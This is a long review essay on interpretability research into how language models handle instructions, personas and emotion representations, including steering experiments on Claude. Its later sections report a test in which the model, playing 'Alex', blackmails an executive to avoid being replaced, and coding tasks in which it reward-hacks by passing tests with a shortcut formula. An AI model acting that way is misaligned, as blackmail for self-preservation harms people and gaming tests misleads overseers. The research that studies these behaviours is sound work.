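They tested the vectors on 163 prompts from IFEval, a public set of instructions that a program can check. Heyman and Vandeputte later compared those results with their own measurements of written instructions. The table gives the percentage of replies that met the format instruction.

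| Model | No instruction, no vector | Vector only | Written instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 30.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 30.1 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 14.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 28.9 | 85.7 |

The first column is above zero because replies sometimes satisfy an instruction by accident, for example by containing no commas. The vectors helped every model, but much less than the written instruction did.

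The vectors worked best for instructions that ask for a general property. In Phi-3, the vectors for writing in lowercase and for highlighting text worked well, and a vector for brevity, at its highest strength, cut one film plot from 324 words to 23. The vector for ending with a particular sentence mostly failed, because the required sentence differed from prompt to prompt and averaging blended them together. "Sound angry" also asks for a general property, so a vector might replace it fairly well, but Stolfo and colleagues tested only instructions about format, length and particular words.

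They also added vectors from the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 to the base versions, which had only been through pretraining. The base models then followed format instructions more often, and in the 2B model these vectors worked better than the base model's own. Some of the mechanisms that an instruction vector acts on must therefore exist before instruction training.

### One mechanism for following orders, or many

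People with volitional facial paresis have trouble following several commands, such as showing their teeth and whistling. A language model could have an equally general weakness only if it follows different kinds of instructions through some shared mechanism. If each kind has its own mechanism, damage that abolishes anger produced on instruction may have to be very close to the anger representation, where it could easily harm provoked anger too.

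Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) make the main claim for a shared mechanism in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* They identified an "instruction-following dimension" that predicts whether a model will comply. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) disagree in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*. They collected correct and incorrect replies to nine kinds of instruction, ranging from exact character counts to formal style and positive reviews, and ran them through three models. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to tell correct replies from incorrect ones. They trained specialist probes on one task each and a general probe on all nine.

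The general probe was less accurate than the specialist probes in all three models. It averaged 0.68 against about 0.75 for the specialists in Gemma 2 2B, 0.72 against about 0.76 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.63 against about 0.71 in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Guessing would give 0.5. If models had a single internal signal for "this reply obeys the instruction", the general probe should have done about as well as the specialists. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate many separate skills.

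Most of that gap comes from tasks such as counting characters, avoiding a word and producing JSON, where the specialists scored above 0.8. Sentiment is the nearest of the nine tasks to an ordered emotion, and there the general probe did about as well as the specialist:

| Model | Sentiment specialist | General probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.63 | 0.63 |

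These are averages over all layers, and the general probe did not match the specialized probes' best scores at any layer. Still, the evidence against a shared mechanism is weakest for the kind of instruction relevant here.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also removed from the activations every direction that one probe relied on, then measured the other probes' accuracy. Removing the general probe's directions barely affected most of the specialist probes, which suggests that those probes were using something else. But the researchers didn't generate text with the altered models, so we don't know whether the models would have stopped following instructions.

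Rocchetti and Ferrara also infer that models monitor their compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand, but this conclusion is much weaker. Their probes were close to chance on the tokens just before the reply and reached 0.85 to 0.95 during it. However, they supplied the replies in advance, and half were incorrect. Before the reply starts, a model has processed only the prompt, so its activations could hardly reveal whether a good or a bad reply was about to follow. Stolfo and colleagues took their vectors from the end of the prompt, and these vectors changed what the models wrote, so some information about the instruction is clearly present by then.

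Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for where that information forms. They used pairs of instructions that apply to the same word, such as giving an adjective's opposite or its comparative form. When they copied the activation at the last token of the instruction into a run that contained the adjective but no instruction, the score of the right answer rose. The model had evidently summarised the instruction before it reached the adjective. Copying from two layers at once raised the score by more than the two separate effects combined. Testing one layer at a time could therefore underestimate how much the instruction summary matters.

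They then traced which attention heads carried information onwards from that token in 1-billion-parameter models. For three of the four tasks in these pairs, the heads in the first layers were nearly the same, while the later heads differed. In their account, a model summarizes instructions using shared components, and the summary then selects a circuit suited to the task. Base models form similar summaries, but according to Bigoulaeva and colleagues they need instruction training before the summaries can select circuits. The tracing followed the strongest attention links without removing any heads, so it shows which heads were active but not which ones the models needed.

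Evidence from other models fits the idea of a common reading stage. *Weight Patching* (2026) identifies the heads in Llama-3.2-3B that matter most for following instructions. These heads attend far more to the words of the instruction than randomly chosen heads or the same heads in the base model do. The paper interprets them as mainly reading rules and passing them on, while the ability to carry out the rules lies elsewhere.

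Even if a model reads all orders through a common stage, it may process other kinds of prompt differently. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares written instructions with worked examples of the same task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues summarise it as finding that the two use different but overlapping attention heads. This is a useful parallel to the order and the insult, since two kinds of text lead to the same output through partly separate components. The parallel is limited, though, because an insult doesn't specify a task as instructions and worked examples do.

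A nonspecific steering effect can also easily be mistaken for a general mechanism. *Who is in Charge?* describes steering on prompts where the system and the user give conflicting instructions. The steering vector increased compliance with whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, but random vectors increased compliance too. A claim to have steered "the" instruction-following route therefore needs evidence that random vectors of the same length have a smaller effect.

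Together, the studies suggest that instructions pass through a partly shared reading stage, followed by more specialised steps. If so, damage to the reading stage should weaken the model's response to many instructions at once, as in volitional paresis. It would leave emotional responses intact only if the same attention heads did not also carry the insult from the customer's message to the reply.

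### How prompting differs from adding a vector

Heyman and Vandeputte found that instructing a model to be sycophantic changed its activations unevenly. The changes tended to be largest at punctuation between sentences and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far several kinds of steering were from this pattern. An error of 0 means the activations are the same as under the written instruction, and 1 means they are no closer to those than the unsteered model's activations are. At the layer where they added a fixed vector, the error rose above 1, so steering moved the activations away from those the instruction produces. The error fell below 1 in later layers, and they suggest that these layers partly restore the model's usual behaviour.

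They then trained a more flexible kind of steering to imitate the instruction:

*h*′ = *h* + α λ(*h*) *v*

The new term λ(*h*) is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* plus a constant, with negative results set to zero, so the strength of the push depends on the token. They applied this push at every layer and trained it to reproduce the prompted activations. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the resulting activations were closer to the prompted ones than were the activations produced by a differently worded instruction for the same trait.

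When its replies were as coherent as prompted ones, this token-by-token steering scored 92.5 out of 100 for three undesirable traits in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 91.5 for prompting and 28.9 for steering with the usual difference in means. A fixed vector at every layer, trained in the same way, scored 95.8, so getting the strength right at each token is not essential for the behaviour, at least when the steering reaches every layer.

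Format instructions were harder to imitate. Across the four models in the first table, token-by-token steering trained to match activations succeeded on 49% to 71% of prompts, compared with 62% to 86% for written instructions. Part of the shortfall arises because one vector can't specify how many sections a reply should have. But for several instruction types, training hardly reduced the error, which suggests that these instructions change activations along more than one direction per layer.

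A model told to be sycophantic may therefore differ from an ordinary one mainly along a single direction at each layer. This would fit the hypothesis that an instruction to show a trait works by activating the model's representation of that trait. A successful imitation cannot prove the hypothesis, however, because the direction could equally represent "the prompt asked for flattery".

### Persona vectors come from contrasting orders

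The standard way to find a direction for a character trait comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues. As Heyman and Vandeputte and Izawa and colleagues describe it, the method starts with a description of a trait such as "evil" and proceeds in four steps:

1. A language model writes five instructions to show the trait, five to show its opposite, and 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear.
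2. The target model answers every question under every instruction, giving 100 combinations on each side.
3. A second language model scores the replies, so that researchers can discard incoherent ones and those that failed to do as instructed.
4. The researchers take the difference in means between the two sets of remaining replies, using the activations at all the words of each reply.

The model is following an instruction on both sides of this comparison, so whatever is common to obeying any instruction should mostly cancel out. This is an advantage over comparing an instruction with no instruction. The content of the instruction cannot cancel out, because the trait always occurs together with the instruction for it, with evil replies under a prompt to be evil and harmless replies under a prompt to be harmless.

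A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Write *E* and *H* for the average activations of evil and harmless replies under their instructions, and *E*₀ and *H*₀ for the averages when the same replies pass through the model without instructions. The persona vector is *E* − *H*, which equals

(*E*₀ − *H*₀) + (*E* − *E*₀) − (*H* − *H*₀)

The first bracket is the difference due to the words of the replies. The other two are what the instructions add when the words stay the same. Suppose *E* is 8, *E*₀ is 5, *H* is 1 and *H*₀ is 2 along some direction. The persona vector's component along that direction is then 7, of which 3 comes from the words of the replies and 4 from having the instructions in the context.

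Heyman and Vandeputte's method runs the same words with and without an instruction. This gives the second kind of bracket, so researchers could compute all three parts. But even the first part would come from replies that a model was instructed to write, and these may exaggerate the trait.

A persona vector made in this way cannot by itself show that emotions take a separate route from instructions. If an insult activated an "angry" persona vector, that would be some evidence that insults and instructions to act angry share a representation. If the insult did not activate the vector, it might take another route, or the vector might mostly track the instruction.

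Zeng and colleagues encountered this dependence on instructions with gpt-oss-20b. The model refused when told to act evil, but did so when they steered it with a vector from a fine-tuned copy. Some refusals remained in the reasoning it writes before answering. This resembles half of a dissociation, because the instruction was blocked while a later stage still worked. But the evil replies depended on the steering, so they don't show that the model has a second route of its own.

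Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, tested whether vectors built from instructions can also detect the same behaviour when it occurs without instruction. They built vectors for eight styles of reasoning from pairs of instructions such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". They then had four models solve multiple-choice problems without any such instruction. Another language model labelled each paragraph of reasoning with one of the eight styles, and the researchers checked how highly the matching vector ranked in the activations.

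The match score is 1 if the right vector always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The vectors scored between 0.35 and 0.54, compared with 0.34 for ranking the styles at random. In all but two models, they did no better than a simple ranking by how common each style was. Random directions also predicted whether the final answer would be correct about as well as the vectors did.

Findings about planning may not apply to anger, and a paragraph can contain both planning and checking, so giving it a single label may understate the vectors' accuracy. Still, we shouldn't assume that a vector made by instructing a model to show a trait will detect that trait when it arises unprompted.

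### Persona directions before instruction training

If persona vectors were only a by-product of following instructions, they should be missing from models that haven't been trained to follow them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for persona vectors in 17 pretraining snapshots of the open model OLMo-3-7B. A base model does not reliably follow a system prompt, so they wrote the start of a story instead. One sentence introduced Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and the next described Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. They compared the model's continuations with those it wrote for a version in which Alex was harmless.

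Usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions for evil formed early, while those for humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from snapshots of the base model also steered the finished chat model towards the same trait. Even the earliest ones worked, although their cosine similarity with the final pretraining vector was only about 0.3. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

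Persona directions don't depend on instruction training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training adjusts how readily a model expresses a persona but doesn't create the persona anew. In their tests, training on example answers reduced the effect of steering towards impoliteness. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective only after the next stage, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

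This suggests that a chat model told to be evil first processes the instruction with mechanisms that post-training has strengthened, then draws on a representation of evil characters learned in pretraining. Steering shows only that the pretraining direction is sufficient for evil behaviour. Ablating that direction and then telling the chat model to be evil would help test whether it is also necessary.

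The story about Alex also does not fully avoid the earlier problem. It contains no instruction, but it describes the trait before the model shows it, so the vector may still partly reflect the description in the context.

A persona set by training alone would avoid this. A model fine-tuned to be hostile needs no description of hostility in its prompt, so instruction-reading heads would have no such description to read. Subtracting an ordinary copy's activations from the hostile copy's on the same text would then give a difference unaffected by any instruction to be hostile, though other side effects of the fine-tuning might still affect it.

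### Three heads that carry persona style

Izawa and colleagues proposed the most precise location anyone has given for a prompted persona, three attention heads in each of two models. They compared persona vectors taken at many points inside the models. The direction for a trait changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply after the single attention layer that contains the three heads, and then stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers.

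To measure how much each attention head in that layer contributed to the persona vector, the researchers took the dot product of the head's component with the vector for the whole layer. A few heads scored much higher than the rest, and they were the same heads for all six personas, which included evil, sycophantic, humorous and helpless ones. Steering these heads under a neutral system prompt raised the trait scores. Steering an MLP's output had little effect across the layers.

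Izawa and colleagues report that what they call style modulation heads have little effect on facts or on instruction-following. One stage serves six personas, as we would expect if different requests feed a common mechanism for style. Anger was not among the six, but nothing suggests that it would be an exception.

The heads might instead copy the instruction from the prompt into the reply. When Izawa and colleagues computed the scores, the system prompt naming the trait was still in the context, so a head that only copied "be evil" would score highly. Steering that head would also change the persona, because later layers would receive the signal that normally follows the instruction. The heads would then belong to the early branch that handles instructions, not to a stage that instructions and insults share.

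Ablating the heads could distinguish the two readings. If this removed a persona that came from fine-tuning, when the prompt contained nothing to copy, the heads would be part of a common stage. If it removed only the prompted persona, the heads would be part of the route for instructions.

### Whether steering counts as a second pathway

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Persona Non Grata* to have found two pathways to a persona. They gave models a personality in three ways: by describing it in a system prompt of about 50 words, by adding five example dialogues to that prompt, or by steering with vectors for the traits. They then compared the activations at the layers they considered most important for safety.

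The two kinds of prompt produced very similar activations, with cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.92. Steering produced activations much less like the prompted ones, with similarities between 0.11 and 0.20. Li and colleagues conclude that there are two distinct pathways, one that works through the meaning of the prompt and another that shifts the activations geometrically.

The similarity between the prompts is less impressive than it looks because the second prompt contained all of the first, so the model had the same 50-word description in context both times. A fairer test would describe the personality in one prompt and only demonstrate it in the other. The results on instructions and worked examples suggest that this might lower the cosines.

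The low figures for steering are probably real, but they describe what happens when an experimenter changes the model's activations from outside. A surgeon can make a patient's mouth move by stimulating the facial nerve with an electrode, and the activity in the cortex will look nothing like that of a voluntary smile. That difference doesn't show that the brain has an extra pathway for smiling. Similarly, the experimenter chooses the layer where a steering vector enters and its strength, and the model has no such input when it runs unaided.

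Li and colleagues could reply that the model must process the added vector somehow, and that a persona can evidently reach the output from an unusual starting point. Both points are true, and they are a good reason to study steering separately from prompting. They show that the later layers can work with different inputs, but a route in the sense used here also needs a cause that occurs in ordinary use, such as an order or an insult.

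Heyman and Vandeputte's results support the same conclusion, since steering matched prompting more closely in later layers and when they trained the steering to imitate a prompt. A low cosine similarity between prompting and steering can therefore result from a crude choice of steering vector, and we expect the similarity to vary with the layer and the method.

The comparison also leaves out provoked emotion, which the question about two routes depends on. A personality description and a set of example dialogues both set the persona in advance, and steering bypasses the prompt. To compare an instructed emotion with a provoked one, researchers first need a way to recognise emotion in a model that has not been told to show it.

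## Emotion features and what they change in the output

To show that emotion drives a model's angry reply, researchers have to find a representation of anger that is active when the model hasn't been told to sound angry, and check that weakening it makes the reply less angry.

The most extensive search for such representations is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expected to find representations of emotion because models learn by predicting human text, and a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. They say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as an emotional person would and that internal representations of emotion concepts drive this behaviour. The term does not imply that Claude experiences emotion.

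### Vectors from stories that never name the emotion

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour and circumstances. In one of the "angry" stories, a neighbour's neglected tree has fallen through the narrator's roof, and a coffee mug shatters when the narrator sets it down too hard.

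They turned the stories into vectors in three steps:

1. They ran each story through Claude and averaged the residual stream over the story's tokens, starting at the 50th, by which point the emotion should be clear.
2. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
3. They recorded activations on deliberately unemotional dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation there, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

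The third step applies the formula for directional ablation to the vector instead of the model's activations. If neutral dialogues varied only in the first of two numbers, a raw vector of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The step reduces the chance that a vector tracks something unrelated to emotion, though the main results also held without it.

These vectors avoid part of the problem with persona vectors, which come from replies written while an instruction to show the trait is still in the context. The finished stories contain no such instruction and never name the emotion. But Claude wrote them on request, so the emotion they portray may be more theatrical than emotion that arises in conversation.

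### Emotions that nobody ordered

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors respond to more than emotional language, since they would otherwise be of little use for studying provoked anger. In the test prompt, a user says they have just taken a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. Only the dose varied, from safe to dangerous, and the activation of the emotion vectors just before Claude's reply changed with it.

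A second version of the test is more convincing because the user is cheerful. They feel great, their pain has gone, and they want help getting more Tylenol. The early layers showed no clear difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially at the last token before the reply. The user wasn't frightened, so this activity could not have reflected the user's mood. Claude had evidently combined the dose with learned information about the drug.

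In most conversations, the user's emotion and a suitable reply have a similar tone, so it is hard to tell which one a vector is tracking. The researchers wrote eight prompts for which the two should differ. In one, a user complains that Claude's last answer was useless, and in another, a user shrugs off weeks of chest pain. They measured the vectors' activations at the end of the user's message, at the last token before the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The activations just before the reply predicted those during the reply better (r = 0.87) than the activations at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

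Claude therefore seems to settle on an emotional tone before it writes the first word. But this result comes from only eight prompts, and the token just before the reply might predict the reply's tone better partly because it is closer to the reply. The same vectors also measured both the prediction and the outcome, so the correlation doesn't measure how emotional the replies would seem to a reader. Still, this token is a useful place to compare an order with an insult, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then but has not yet produced any angry words.

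At this token the "loving" vector became more active on all eight prompts, including the complaint, so Claude's usual response to criticism is closer to warmth than to anger. In other conversations, the "angry" vector did become active without an instruction to be angry. In one, a user asked how to keep young, low-income players spending money in a mobile game, and the vector was active while Claude listed the possible harms in its reasoning. It was somewhat less active during the refusal that followed.

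### Changing preferences and conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues steered with the vectors to test whether they affect what Claude does. One experiment measured Claude's preferences among 64 activities, such as being trusted with something important, formatting data into tables, and helping to defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, and converted the 4,032 choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. An activity's rating correlated positively with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and negatively with how strongly it activated the "hostile" one (r = −0.74).

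They then steered at the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with its rival would win about 77% of their comparisons after the first change and about 15% after the second. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the better a vector's activation had predicted preferences, the more steering with it changed them (r = 0.85).

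However, this steering was very strong, at 0.5 times the typical length of an activation vector at that layer. When the researchers steered with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 and asked about defrauding elderly people, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, Claude no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preferences may therefore have come from Claude misreading the activity rather than liking it more.

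The experiments on misconduct used much weaker steering. In one, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that the company will soon replace Alex and the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The table gives the results for this scenario.

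| Steering at strength 0.05 | Runs in which Alex blackmails the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effects were not simply due to unpleasant emotions making Claude behave worse. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at a strength of 0.025, but less so at higher strengths. At 0.1, it made Alex tell the whole company about the affair, so Alex had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

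Another experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude could admit this or cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it away from "desperate" at strength 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they steered it towards "desperate" at the same strength. (The lower figure is not the rate without steering.) "Calm" had the opposite effect. Claude cheated about 65% of the time when steered strongly away from calm and about 10% of the time when steered strongly towards it.

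Adding the "desperate" vector is therefore sufficient to increase blackmail and cheating. It's less certain that Claude's misbehavior without steering depends on this vector. Steering away from "desperate" eliminated blackmail, but it can push the activations past the point where desperation is merely absent, just as zeroing a direction can overshoot calm. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of the evidence for emotion-like states in models, cites a case where steering and ablation gave different results. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that tracks how much the model prefers a task. Steering along it changed the model's choices, but ablating it left ordinary choices almost unchanged.

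There is some evidence that the vector also influences Claude's behaviour without steering. In one programming task, "desperate" became more active as tests failed, stayed high while Claude considered a trick, and fell once the trick had worked. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" activations before Claude had written anything. With only six versions, though, some other difference between the prompts could explain both the activations and the blackmail.

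### Cheating without any sign of emotion

In one programming task, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. The hardest test allowed a ten-thousandth of a second for 100,000 numbers, and Python's own highly optimised function took about five times as long. But the numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a simple formula could give the total without adding them up.

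Without steering, Claude used this trick in 30% of runs. In one of the honest runs, it tried several alternatives, concluded that the time limit was unrealistic, and submitted the ordinary function. When steered towards "desperate" at strength 0.05, it cheated every time. Its code checked ten numbers in the list and, if they were evenly spaced, used the formula for the whole list, so it could return a wrong total if the list was irregular elsewhere. Claude's reasoning was businesslike and showed no sign of desperation.

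Steering away from "calm" at the same strength also made Claude cheat every time, but the emotion was visible in the text. Claude interrupted itself, wrote "WAIT" four times in a row, wondered whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed.

The businesslike cheating shows that a representation can change Claude's conduct without visibly changing its tone. It cannot show that instructions and emotions take separate routes, because the researchers tested only the added vector's effects on tone and conduct. They did not also instruct Claude to sound desperate or to cheat. The experiment therefore differs from studies of emotional facial paresis, in which neurologists compare two causes of the same movement.

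Even the separation between tone and conduct may not reflect separate internal routes, because the same push can have very different visible effects depending on how likely each outcome was beforehand. Suppose steering adds 3 to the log-odds of two events. An event's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't. An event with a 30% chance, like cheating on this task, would rise to about 90%. An emotional outburst with a 0.1% chance, a plausible figure for the middle of a programming task, would rise to only about 2%. Someone reading a few transcripts would probably see frequent cheating and no outbursts, although the push was equally strong in both cases.

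The blackmail runs support this explanation. In those runs, the same vector at the same strength made Claude's reasoning frantic, with Alex insisting that threatening the executive was its only chance to survive. The vector can therefore affect tone when the context allows it. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that visible signs of emotion generally increased with steering strength. Separate components in later layers may still control tone and conduct, but testing this would require removing them one at a time.

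The distinction between tone and conduct matters when trying to create two altered copies of a model that correspond to the two patients. An ablation might make the insulted shop chatbot polite, yet the chatbot might still deny the customer a refund it would have given to someone courteous. A test that scored only the wording would wrongly count this as a loss of affect-driven output, when the ablation had removed only the angry tone.

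### Emotion vectors in open models

Models other than Claude also have emotion vectors. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 20 emotions and a neutral category from 12 open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models were the base and instruction-trained versions from six families. Jeong measured how similar every pair of vectors was within each model, then compared these patterns across models. The instruction-trained models from five of the families had similar patterns, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. The exception was Gemma-3 1B, whose base version correlated with the other models at only about 0.2, possibly in part because of numerical errors.

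In those five families, the base and instruction-trained versions had nearly the same pattern, with correlations above 0.91. So the arrangement of emotions, like many persona directions, seems to form in pretraining. In Claude, post-training mainly changed how active the vectors were. Just before replies, restrained emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less active.

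Models that share an arrangement of emotions can still behave very differently. Under repeated pressure from a user, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned a correct answer in 80% of Jeong's scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B in 20%, yet their emotion patterns correlated at 0.81. Jeong's work therefore supports the claim that models represent emotions in similar ways, but not that desperation makes them cheat.

Jeong also found that vectors from text a model reads can differ greatly from vectors taken while it writes emotional stories on request. The two patterns correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. These low correlations may not show that a model handles ordered emotion separately, because changing details of the writing method, such as the number of prompts or the token at which activations are recorded, reduced the correlation between two versions of that method to 0.02 or 0.03. A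 researcher who compares vectors from ordered and provoked anger therefore needs to keep every other detail of the method the same.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked three open models to label the emotions in Reddit comments, then measured how easily a classifier could use the models' activations to distinguish each pair of emotions. Like Sofroniew and colleagues, who used a different method, they found that the main differences between emotions correspond to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), which psychologists use to describe human emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since even simple numerical representations of emotion words might show the same pattern.

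Choi and Weber also steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct along a direction between anger and joy. They used the prompt "Write one sentence" so that any emotion would come from the steering. Three people rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing which way the researchers had steered.

| Steered towards | Pleasantness of tone | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

Steering worked in both directions, but steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity. About 40% of the recognisable words were swear words. Choi and Weber suggest that steering towards anger pushed the activations into a region the model never reaches in normal use, or that post-training had weakened its representations of negative emotion. Steering through a neutral state first produced slightly more real words but did not improve the coherence ratings.

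The asymmetry appeared in a test of only one strength and one pair of emotions, so it may not apply to anger in general. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude strongly towards anger, it still wrote furious but intelligible emails.

Choi and Weber also describe work by Sun and colleagues, who steered three Llama and Qwen models along directions for valence and arousal. Changing arousal affected how often the models refused requests and how much they flattered users. Sun and colleagues propose that steering does this by making particular words more or less likely, since words typical of refusals tend to be unpleasant and low in arousal. If they are right, steering changes some behavior by changing word choice, so tone and behavior are less separate than the businesslike cheating suggests.

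### Whose emotion the vectors represent

In everyday speech, an angry person stays angry for a while. Claude's emotion vectors are more local, tracking whatever emotion matters for the current passage and the words about to follow. If a text says that one friend is calm and another is afraid, the vector for each emotion becomes active again when the text refers back to that friend. Claude can therefore keep a consistent tone by looking up earlier emotions through attention, without holding any one emotion active throughout. (A search for a lasting emotional state found no convincing sign of one.)

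The same vectors are active for the user, the assistant and people in stories, so they also aren't specific to Claude's own character. To see how Claude distinguishes between speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations between a person and an AI assistant, randomly assigning each speaker an emotion. They then computed four sets of vectors, covering each speaker's emotion during their own turns and during the other speaker's turns.

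Claude distinguished the current speaker from the other speaker, rather than the user from the assistant. The vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns was very similar to the one for the user's anger during the user's turns. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion also matched each other. But the current-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with two generic characters.

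Steering showed that the two kinds of vector work differently, which the angle alone would not prove. The researchers gave Claude a simple greeting and steered its reply. With a present-speaker fear vector, Claude wrote as if it were frightened and needed help. With an other-speaker fear vector, it reassured the user that they were safe, and with an other-speaker anger vector, it apologised. The present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker anger vector were those for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile".

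When a customer insults the shop chatbot, the model first represents the anger as the other speaker's, and in Claude that representation encourages an apology. A hostile reply would need a further step that activates anger as the present speaker's emotion. An order to answer furiously would not need this step, though the model would first have to read the order. The insult therefore probably has an early stage that the order does not share, even if both end up activating the present speaker's anger. An experimenter might be able to block the reaction to the customer without affecting the response to the order.

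### Whether the vectors represent emotions at all

Williams accepts that these internal states respond systematically to situations and influence behaviour. The objection, published in October 2026, is that states other than emotions could do the same. Williams considers several alternatives:

- **Preferences.** The model may favour some outcomes over others without having anything that works like a pleasant or unpleasant state.
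- **Value judgements.** It may represent 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol as a bad thing to take, much as a person can judge something to be bad without being upset.
- **Attributions.** It may represent somebody as afraid, including the assistant, in the way that one person can recognise another's fear.
- **Role-play.** It may be acting the part of a frightened character.

To tell emotions from these alternatives, Williams looks for effects that pleasant and unpleasant states have in people and animals. A model should seek more of what causes it pleasure and less of what causes it displeasure. It might also act to change its own state, as a person takes a painkiller for a headache. Bad moods also make people attend to threats and read ambiguous situations pessimistically. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test for most of these effects. They found that "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail,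 which does not fit a simple contrast between seeking more and seeking less.

All speakers share the same emotion vectors, which fits the attribution reading well. Williams also says that people's own emotions are not neutral between speakers in this way, because we experience them as ours. But people probably use some of the same brain mechanisms for their own emotions and for those of others, so shared vectors do not rule out emotion-like states in a model. Something else in the model might treat the assistant's emotions differently.

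Williams also distinguishes two senses of role-play. In situational role-play, the model temporarily pretends to have an emotion because a user asks it to or something in the prompt suggests it should. In persona-selection role-play, the pretence is permanent. The model learned to represent many characters in pretraining, post-training selected and refined one of them as the assistant, and any emotion the assistant shows is a fictional state the model gives that character.

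The same vectors are active when a user asks Claude to play a sad character and when Claude responds sadly in its own voice. Williams takes this as some evidence that the unprompted sadness is no more real than the requested kind. The overlap also suggests that requested and unprompted emotion may share a representation, although a vector can be active in both cases without causing the tone in both.

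The persona-selection account predicts that a model's emotional responses will change when it adopts a different persona. None of the steering experiments on Claude tested this, but the effects of post-training are consistent with it. Post-training changed the emotion vectors in much the same way on neutral and distressing prompts (r = 0.90), as one might expect if post-training were adjusting a single character's temperament.

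Sofroniew and colleagues had already replied to the suggestion that this is "just" character simulation. They agree that the vectors probably come from machinery for modelling characters, but argue that Claude does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever represents the assistant's emotions also affects what Claude does. In the blackmail scenario, the model threatens the executive whether the desperation is its own or that of a character called Alex.

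Williams agrees that a model that only plays an emotional character could do a lot of damage. Whether the model is playing a character or has emotion-like states may still matter for predicting which situations will trigger the behaviour and which kinds of training would prevent it. Williams concludes that the evidence has not yet established that models have such states, not that they lack them.

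Sofroniew and colleagues answer the points about attribution and role-play well enough for the question of routes. If a model's output is angry because the model represents the assistant as angry, and nobody instructed it to be angry, the output is affect-driven in the sense used here.

The other alternatives are harder to rule out, especially for "desperate". In an experiment Williams discusses, Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to navigate a maze described in text. They found a direction that tracks how well the model is doing relative to its goals, and steering towards failure made the model repeatedly doubt and correct itself. Part of the "desperate" vector could be a similar signal that the current approach isn't working. That would explain why the vector led Claude to try a trick without sounding upset, and removing it would then disable a response to failure rather than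 an emotional route. To check this, researchers could remove the failure direction from the "desperate" vector and see whether the rest still makes Claude cheat.

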